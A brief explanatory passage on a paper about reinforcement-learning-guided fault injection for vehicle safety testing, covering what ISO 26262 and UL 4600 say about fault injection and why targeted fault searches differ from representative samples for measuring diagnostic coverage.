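*Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports that ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for testing hardware and software, measuring diagnostic coverage, and checking that engineers have implemented safety requirements and protective mechanisms correctly. The paper also reports that UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires fault injection as part of showing which faults the design covers and how it limits their effects. As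 the paper describes them, neither standard specifies a targeted search.

Engineers need a representative sample of faults, or one with corrected weights, to measure diagnostic coverage, because a list of the worst faults would give a misleading percentage. But they can use the faults and moments that a targeted search finds to check whether a particular mechanism works when the car most needs it.
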